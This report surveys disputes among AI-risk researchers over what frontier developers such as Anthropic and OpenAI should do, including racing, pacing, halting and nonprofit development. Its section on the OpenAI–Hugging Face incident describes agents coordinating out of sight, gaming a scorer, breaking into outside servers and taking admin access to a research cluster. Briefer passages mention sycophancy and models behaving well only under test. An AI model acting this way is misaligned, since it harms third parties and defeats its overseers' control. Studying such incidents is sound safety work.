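# What AI Developers Should Do: Disagreements Among Existential-Risk Researchers

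## Who is disagreeing, and about what

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers who study existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) worry that people will build systems more capable than themselves and then fail to control them. Most of these researchers agree that the danger is serious, but they disagree about what AI companies should do. Some want a careful company to stay among the leaders and draw its rivals towards safer practices. Some want all the companies to slow down together, and some want them to stop. Others want nonprofits rather than companies to build the most advanced AI.

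The companies in question are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level in the world, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A law needs a more precise definition, and Anthropic has proposed one. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and also exceed a size threshold, such as $500 million in revenue from AI.

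Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers usually train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a think-tank commentary, gives the example of a program trained to collect points in a racing game. It learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

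Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds still better AI. The computer scientist I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. If the loop runs fast, people have less time to notice and correct a badly aligned system, and a faulty system may help design its own successor.

Researchers in these debates often use the term "theory of change", which means an account of how an action should lead to the result one wants. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses it for the reasoning behind the company's founding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that if Anthropic builds powerful AI carefully and publishes its safety methods, other companies will adopt them, and the world will run less risk than if Anthropic did not exist. Many of Anthropic's critics share its fears but reject this reasoning.

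### The people

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and are now the best-known academics warning about AI. In October 2026 they joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international AI regulator and public disclosure of AI security breaches, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

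Several nonprofit institutes work on the problem full time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of them and the most prominent advocate of a halt. METR tests what AI models can do and investigates cases in which they misbehave. The AI Futures Project makes forecasts and wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents become good at AI research and improve themselves ever faster. Bengio launched LawZero, based in Montreal, in June 2025 to build safer models away from commercial pressure, with $30 million from donors (Fortune, 2025). The governments of Canada and Germany have since committed more than $200 million, according to Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

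Many other researchers work on safety inside AI companies, and people move between these companies and outside organizations. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, and explains why in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026).

The disagreement also includes writers on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and personal newsletters, who often read the companies' publications more closely than anyone else. One prolific writer, Zvi Mowshowitz, went through Amodei's November essay principle by principle within two days of its publication. In that response, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

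### What they accept and what they dispute

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included the heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thereby endorsed the view that their own technology might cause human extinction.

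The drafters kept the text to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signatories, according to a news report of the time, *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'*. The statement includes no recommendations about what anyone should do. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter demanding that AI laboratories pause their largest experiments. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then. The models of 2023 were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous model would behave, Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), so nobody could have used the extra time well.

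The agreement has held, and inside Anthropic it is unusually explicit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees are more worried than junior ones. These are personal judgements that nobody can check against a track record, but they are not unusual among researchers. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Nolan also cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.

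The dispute is largely about the race between developers, and whether a company can do anything about it except compete well. Amodei calls stopping both infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. Bengio denies that the race is inevitable. "The race is not a law of nature," he said on 23 September 2026 in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He argued that the companies chose to race and could choose to slow down, though he advised the Council not to count on their doing so. Altman and Amodei addressed the same meeting, and Bengio found their speeches very similar to his own, but he objects to what they do afterwards.

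### Why the quarrel sharpened in 2026

For years much of this was an argument about the future. In July 2025 Brookings could still see "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research, even at the level of an ordinary technician. That judgement is out of date. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Questions about what a developer should do when self-improvement begins have become questions about this month's training runs. The main events came close together:

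- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and on 26 August it published its findings alongside an outside investigation.
- In late July 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.
- On 7 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in public over the race to superintelligence.
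- Later that autumn's debate took much of its vocabulary from Amodei's first essay on pacing, which he also published in September.
- On 8 October Bengio appealed to safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers.
- By 10 November Anthropic's plans for a stock-market listing had produced a prospectus that acknowledges existential risks from AI, as Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* noted.
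- On 30 November Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model in a second essay, and hours later Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

AI agents are models that carry out long series of actions on a computer. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No person had told the agents to do this.

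OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, known as a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked on isolated virtual computers with no open internet access and no contact with one another, and did not have the full safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. Most of what followed came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

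There had been warnings during training in May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this late in the month. The staff who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know about the notes or grasp their importance. They repaired and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

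Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments.

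Within hours the agents had a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They continued because they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. On 11 July about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that they were mainly looking for clues to how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to a search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the flags were obtained.

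Researchers most often quote the agents' written reasoning. Some agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task but took part anyway. One stopped for this reason, then continued after another agent sent it a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and collected passwords and keys. They also took over part of a customer's application at Modal, a cloud-computing company. Between 13 and 19 July, they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later.

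The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and informed the police. Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. It delayed its frontier training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

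People on every side cite the incident because it provides a detailed, real-world record of misaligned agents working together against their developer's controls. Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults. He thinks that within six to twelve months one could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and he wants every frontier developer to act as if the incident had been its own. Altman said that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", a remark quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Bengio cited the incident to the Security Council as a reason to license frontier AI. Advocates of a halt can point to the signs that OpenAI's own staff saw in May.

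The incident is less worrying if a better-run company would have avoided it, which is roughly what believers in a careful frontier developer would expect. OpenAI's own findings support that reading. It reports that its models were over 100 times less prone to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. It also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the outside investigators did not test those claims, which fell outside their remit. They had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools, which they call often unreliable, to get through the transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided anything as serious partly through luck. There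 is strong evidence of what the agents did, but much less evidence on whether good management would reliably have stopped them.

### Four positions

The positions overlap, and one person can hold more than one. Amodei's recent essays belong in the first two rows of the table.

| Position | Who argues for it | What it asks a frontier developer to do tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the frontier and lead by example | Amodei, for Anthropic | Keep training leading models, publish safety methods and risk analyses, and give outside evaluators access close to an employee's |
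| Keep building, but slow down together | Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | Work with rivals and governments on ways to slow everyone down, and to check that everyone has |
| Stop first, then negotiate | MIRI | Stop training more capable models, and do not restart until set conditions hold |
| Build outside commercial firms | Bengio, for LawZero | Train no new frontier model without first showing independent experts that it is safe; safety-minded staff should leave for nonprofits |

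## Stay at the frontier and lead by example

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The company now trains some of the most capable models in the world while warning that such models could cause a catastrophe. Its justification begins with the claim, which Amodei makes in the November essay, that the chance of disaster depends largely on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

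Several organisations can build powerful AI, so a careful company that stayed out would leave the work to the others. If it takes part, the world gets at least one well-made system, and Amodei expects such systems to be among the best defences against badly made ones. That alone would be a weak justification, since one careless rival could still cause the catastrophe, so the theory depends on changing how rivals behave.

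### How the race to the top should work

Amodei calls this process the race to the top. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The company builds strong models carefully and publishes its methods for shaping their behaviour and preventing misuse. Other developers can then use the methods without having to invent them.
2. Its good practices attract talented recruits, and sometimes customers and favourable press.
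3. Rivals want the same people and the same business, so they match the practices.
4. The company publishes detailed analyses of the risks its models pose, which helps the public and lawmakers to oversee the whole industry.

His main example comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many of them chose it because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in X. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

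The story is plausible, but the person telling it has the most interest in its being true, and he names neither a practice nor a rival. It is easiest to believe for practices that recruits can see from outside and that are easy to copy, such as publishing a risk report. It is harder to believe for practices that slow a company down, because a rival that copies them gives up what the companies are competing for.

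Amodei says the race to the top works for a company that isn't in the lead, but less powerfully than for one that is. He admits that leading has a drawback, since "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension, imperfectly and with many mistakes, and that its record supports the strategy overall. Researchers also disagree about how much a lead helps safety and how long it lasts.

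He also denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Many critics think Anthropic is doing just that. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and other prominent figures signed the MisAnthropic Statement. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) reports that the signatories accuse the company of warning about recursively self-improving AI while racing "to build it first".

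### A critic's list of reasons in favour

One of the fuller lists of arguments for Anthropic's strategy comes from someone who rejects it. The pseudonymous author of *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a LessWrong essay signed CA23, infers the strategy from the company's conduct rather than its statements. In this reading Anthropic means to race to the strongest AI it can still control, stop there and spend its lead on alignment research, then complete the explosion in capabilities and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive move that would make the world safe. CA23 calls the plan deeply flawed but first offers six points in its defence:

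- Lasting safety from existential risk is very hard to achieve, and this is one of the few complete plans for getting there.
- If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the plan might be the best one available.
- People today are not especially moral, which might be a reason for Anthropic to gather power.
- Anthropic's models are plainly less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's.
- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
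- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, which would otherwise have been worse.

The last two support the race to the top directly. The second assumes that most of what these researchers fear will not happen, and the third will not reassure anyone who already thinks the company too powerful. The fourth is somewhat persuasive after the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents were OpenAI's. But good everyday behaviour is weak evidence about much more capable systems, and Anthropic's model, Claude, has also carried out intrusions, as one of the complaints below shows.

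### Calvin's nine complaints and Amodei's nine sacrifices

The most detailed public argument about Anthropic's record was in October 2026. The company had shared a draft federal AI safety bill with a few congressional offices, and the draft had leaked. Advocates of regulation disliked it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft and promised revisions. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, was not satisfied, and wrote on 19 October that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei answered two days later in a long post on X.

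Calvin's underlying question was what kind of company Anthropic is. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out his nine reasons for asking and summarizes Amodei's answers. Two of the reasons concern the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published rules that call for stronger safeguards on stronger models.

| What Calvin criticised | What Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| 1. An in-house team to design computer chips | Ordinary business, older than his call for pacing |
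| 2. Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| 3. Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks | The same |
| 4. Huge internal use of computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
| 5. Version 3 of the RSP, which drops the promise to slow or stop alone if the company cannot give enough assurance about risk | The company needed the flexibility |
| 6. A weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside the RSP, with nothing binding on models used inside the company | The company needed the flexibility |
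| 7. A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed Claude's hacking of outsiders on a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| 8. The comment "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House reached an accord with the industry on superintelligence | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| 9. A draft bill that would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model | Anthropic could have handled it better |

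Amodei took responsibility for the last three and agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. But Mowshowitz notes that Amodei seems to think a company making hard decisions quickly should expect some errors, so a few do not show that anything is wrong with how it works.

His answer on the first four gets the dates right, at least where the public can check them. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) dates from 5 August, more than a month before his first essay on pacing. But the chip team and the computing deals continued after he published it, so the fact that they began before September does little to show whether Anthropic is speeding up the race. Amodei gave a better answer almost six weeks after the exchange, when he announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model and wait before using new models to improve their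 successors.

Amodei also offered a list of his own, nine things Anthropic had done within the year that were good for safety and bad for business. He argued that they far outweighed Calvin's:

- It helped to pass SB 53, California's AI safety law, at a time when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
- It put strict biological safeguards on its models.
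- It held back its Mythos models from general release for about four months until it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks.
- It published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay calling for regulation.
- It fought the US Department of War over the military's use of its models.
- It supported export controls on chips.
- It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control.
- It published long risk reports and descriptions of its models.
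- It gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Several of these clearly lost the company money or market position. Amodei wrote of the Mythos delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz accepts that the losses were substantial and sees no sinister motive behind any of the nine. But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left the company little choice, sometimes in ways the public could not see. If so, those cases are weaker evidence of its character.

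The two lists also cover different things, so both men can be right about their facts. Most of Amodei's items concern misuse, regulation, China or openness. None is a decision to train stronger models more slowly, since the Mythos delay held back public access to models that already existed. Calvin's first six items are nearly all about speed, or about whether anything binds Anthropic when it uses powerful models internally. Calvin's list is more relevant to somebody mainly worried that self-improving AI will escape control, and until 30 November Anthropic could point to little that answered it.

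Even the later delay may have been less costly than it looks. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but if investors do reward caution, that supports the race to the top, which depends on caution being profitable, and makes it harder to treat each cautious act as a sacrifice.

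### What rivals have actually copied

If the theory is right, other companies should by now be doing things they would not have done without Anthropic. CA23 thinks there are probably some examples of this, and so does Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning in about late August. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh doubts that the company has made the world better off, but credits it with setting important precedents on safety and transparency, publishing useful alignment research, working on regulation and doing a great deal to warn the public about AI's risks. Tracing a particular rival's practice to a particular Anthropic example is much harder.

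Written safety frameworks are the best candidate for a case of Anthropic leading by example. Anthropic published the first version of its RSP in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both rest on a similar idea that certain dangerous capabilities should trigger certain safeguards. The order fits Amodei's account. But the British government had also asked the leading companies for written safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them.

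Other companies adopted the RSP's general framework more than its firmest promise, which was to pause. *Anthropic has solved alignment* (2026), a LessWrong post that may be partly ironic, argues that Anthropic designed the RSP so that competitors would adopt similar commitments, that they did not, and that the promise to pause became a handicap for the one company that had made it. The claim that competitors did not follow is too strong if it refers to frameworks in general. Applied only to the promise to pause, the post's account matches the reason Amodei gives for changing it, that the company needed flexibility. One would also expect the race to the top to fail on this promise, because it is expensive to keep and a recruit can't easily tell whether a company would keep it.

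Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with almost as much access as employees, are a more recent test of leading by example. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else. The company has since begun working with some, and the White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic's example seems to have spread through government as much as through competition for staff. The same is true of SB 53. Once a law requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, a rival's framework is no longer evidence of Anthropic's influence, though Anthropic can claim some credit for the law.

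Market pressure can also discourage companies from copying responsible practices. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this to win customers. The safeguards may well be right, but their strictness gave rivals a reason not to copy them. On export controls, another of his nine items, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI has been withdrawing its support while Anthropic keeps its own.

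In the clearest recent case of one developer following another, Anthropic followed OpenAI. OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses, which measure how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. Companies guard these figures because they reveal how fast the underlying models are improving. A shared measure like this could help the companies agree on a pace. Zarkesh, writing in late November, called the disclosure "a true olive branch", made with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, but noted that a scheme based on this measure might suit OpenAI commercially. According to Mowshowitz (2026), Anthropic released relative figures of its own on 4 December in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*.

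That is good evidence that leading developers respond to one another's examples, but weaker evidence that the industry needs Anthropic in particular at the frontier, since the example came from the company Anthropic's founders left.

### The trouble with believing oneself the safest

Zarkesh, who joined because of the theory, raises a more personal objection in the letter. If you believe your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and you can use that reason to set aside a safety principle whenever it becomes hard to follow. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that risked falling behind.

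By this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Some older evidence for the middle stage comes from a 2023 LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*. One participant recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not leading it, to avoid worsening the race. This second-hand memory of one remark can't establish that Anthropic ever had such a policy, but it does show that people close to the company were hearing this version of the strategy.

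Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic has sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself, by helping Chinese developers, who train their own models on the outputs of its models (a technique called distillation), and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement. Zarkesh worries even more about what the company has to believe about its rivals. Distrust of them is a large part of its reason for being in front, so a kinder view of OpenAI would make its own speed harder to defend. Employees feel this too, and Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to consider that work done with pride might have made the world worse.

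The business analyst Ben Thompson had come to a similar view without any special concern for existential risk. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), he argued that the company's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. In a longer passage, which Molly White copied into her reading log, *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, he explains that Anthropic's staff don't see this as hypocrisy because they really believe that they alone take superintelligence seriously, and so believe the safety justifications are true.

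The justifications may still be true. A company that really was the most careful would find the same arguments convincing, and critics would still see them as convenient for the company. But the objection does weaken Anthropic's sincerity as evidence. Most critics in this debate grant that its leaders mean what they say. If sincere belief produces the same decisions as self-interest, outsiders have to judge by the cases in which the two diverge. Anthropic's record in those cases is mixed. Zarkesh counts the embedded evaluators, the training delay and a transfer of capabilities researchers to safety work as meaningful sacrifices. Zarkesh also feared that Anthropic would find it hard to trust competitors enough to support a shared mechanism for pacing, but the company's release of its loss figures days later is slight evidence against that fear.

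Trust matters because a company's example won't influence people who distrust the company. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports, as a central point of the letter, that displaying one's own standards does little to influence other companies without communication and shared standards. A firm that tells its rivals they cannot be trusted with the technology is unlikely to persuade them to follow its example.

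### The duty to change the circumstances

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI describes the excuse that leaders of AI companies give for racing to build superintelligence. They see a sizable chance that it would destroy humanity, but they can't stop its development, so they try to race more safely than their competitors. Soares says he has no confident answer about whether this is moral, but he is confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence takes on an even greater one, to "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*".

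The argument does not depend on Soares's own view that companies should stop. If, as the leaders say, the race is forcing them to do something they would otherwise consider reckless, their first priority should be to end or restrain it rather than to win it.

Part of his complaint is that Amodei does not speak plainly. In September, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on television whether he really believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei brought up Jacob Coxon's recent resignation and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost at once. Amodei has been franker in writing, and he signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But far more people watch television than read his essays, and a company gives up much less by answering a direct question than by delaying a model.

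Anthropic's defenders have a better reply on action. In June Amodei explained why the company had until then asked governments mainly for transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effects on jobs. He wrote that these were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible while AI's most radical effects still lay in the future. The same month Anthropic published a report on its progress towards recursive self-improvement. In it, the company urged rivals and partners to help build what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes as an international regime of AI arms control. Amodei published his proposals for pacing in September, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that both Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, responded favourably.

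So Anthropic has tried to change the circumstances, but the claim that it has done everything in its power is harder to defend. The draft bill that Calvin criticised was already with congressional offices in September, and it contained nothing about pacing. Cimino said this was because the idea was so new that the company was still working out whether it could become law. Asking only for what seems politically possible is also somewhat circular when you are one of the few people whose warnings could change what is possible.

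Karpf doubts that Amodei is the right person to do this. He agrees that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to tell investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He also objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei partly meets that objection in his November essay, published eleven days after Soares's post, where he asks for legislation that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else.

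## Sell products, or build without them

A company that wants to lead the field by example has to pay for training frontier models, which costs billions of dollars each. OpenAI and Anthropic raise the money by selling AI and by persuading investors that they will sell much more of it. Neither company began with a product. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. Its leaders came to think that donors would never pay for the computing power they wanted, so in 2019 they set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

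Anthropic made the same move about two years after its founding. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, as the company explained the following March. It started selling Claude in 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and the models the public already had. So a developer can study a strong model without customers, at least for a while. Holding Claude back delayed the race by a few months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime.

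### Releasing models one after another

Iterative deployment means releasing successive models to the public so that society and developers learn from each. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, was the first document to make the full case for it. The company used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to such systems would be safer than a sudden one. People would get used to each model while the stakes were still fairly low, and governments would have time to regulate. It said most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so developers would learn more by releasing models and quickly correcting problems than by planning without real-world evidence. The company wanted to avoid humanity having only "one shot to get it right".

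This is also an argument against holding models back. If a company keeps training better models but stops releasing them, capabilities rise without outsiders seeing it. When the company finally releases a model, or a rival releases its equal, everyone has to adapt to several generations of progress at once. This is a good objection to training in secret, but a much weaker one to halting training as well, because then only better chips and research ideas can accumulate.

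In the 2023 essay, OpenAI wrote that releases might one day do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race, and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The essay also described two protections against commercial pressure: the cap on investors' returns and a nonprofit that could overrule the business. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, but the nonprofit still appoints the company's board.

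By March 2025 OpenAI was more confident. *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. Developers who expect a jump can only practice for it, and should treat today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI said it had held back GPT-2, an early language model, for this reason. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thought developers could make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

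Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called this a rewriting of history. In his view, GPT-2 was an early case of iterative deployment, because the company released progressively larger versions during 2019 and learned from each one. Fortune (2025) reports a more serious complaint, that the new position favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Anyone worried about extinction would want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, since evidence of danger might come too late.

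OpenAI published its most recent example on 20 July 2026, the day before it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it described limited internal use of a model trained to work on one task for a long time. The model failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It then improved the model's alignment, added monitoring that follows a whole course of action, and restored limited access. It concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment.

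The example is good evidence that real use teaches developers things they would not learn from tests alone. But OpenAI learned this from internal use, without launching the model publicly or earning revenue from it, so the example supports gradual use of new models better than it supports selling them.

### Alignment as ordinary engineering

Some researchers expect commercial development to solve most of the alignment problem. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that AI is profitable largely because it is more controllable than human labour. If they are right, any company with customers has a reason to make its models follow instructions. Developers can also inspect and adjust every part of a model, which no employer can do with a worker's brain. Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent.

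In this kind of engineering, customers can expose a fault quickly, but their approval can also help cause it, as happened in April 2025. OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. Users complained, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's own review found that some expert testers had thought before the launch that the model seemed slightly off, but the company had gone ahead because people in the trials liked it.

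The engineering view is most convincing for faults that users notice and developers have time to fix. But a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test could pass every round of this process. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a LessWrong essay, disputes the deeper assumption that AI will remain a "mere tool" indefinitely, under human direction and control. If that stops being true at some level of capability, developers may learn little from their experience with tools about systems beyond that level.

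### What revenue can buy

In the 2023 essay, OpenAI also wrote that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. This is the strongest reason for safety researchers to accept commercial development, because they need frontier models to study how frontier models misbehave, and so far only customers and investors have been willing to pay what those models cost. Anthropic's computing deals come to $500 billion. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has raised or been promised roughly $235 million, about one two-thousandth as much. Bengio concedes part of the point when he tells safety staff that they have "vastly more information and resources" than the public.

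Revenue could pay for safety research, but each company decides how much to spend on it, and OpenAI's record on this is poor.

### What selling does to safety work

Critics say that products take staff and computing power away from safety. Their best-known example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, created in 2023 to learn how to align superintelligence before anyone built it. OpenAI publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the team. Jan Leike, who co-led it, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) summarizes his main charge in its title. Lawfare, a legal and policy site, quotes him as saying that the team had been "struggling for compute" and "sailing against the wind". His co-leader, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported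 soon afterwards, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share of computing resources.

That is a clear case of a company failing to give safety work the resources it had promised. It does not prove that products took the computing power, since other research needed it too. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work, so he evidently did not think that every company with products deprives its safety researchers of resources.

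OpenAI has kept reorganising its safety staff. According to the technology news site The Next Web, it lost its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Brundage resigned, and disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months. Later in 2026 it merged safety work into its research organisation to give safety a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. The change might do that, or it might leave safety staff reporting to managers whose main job is to release models, and outsiders can't tell which from an organisation chart. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed several more departures from the safety and alignment teams as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public.

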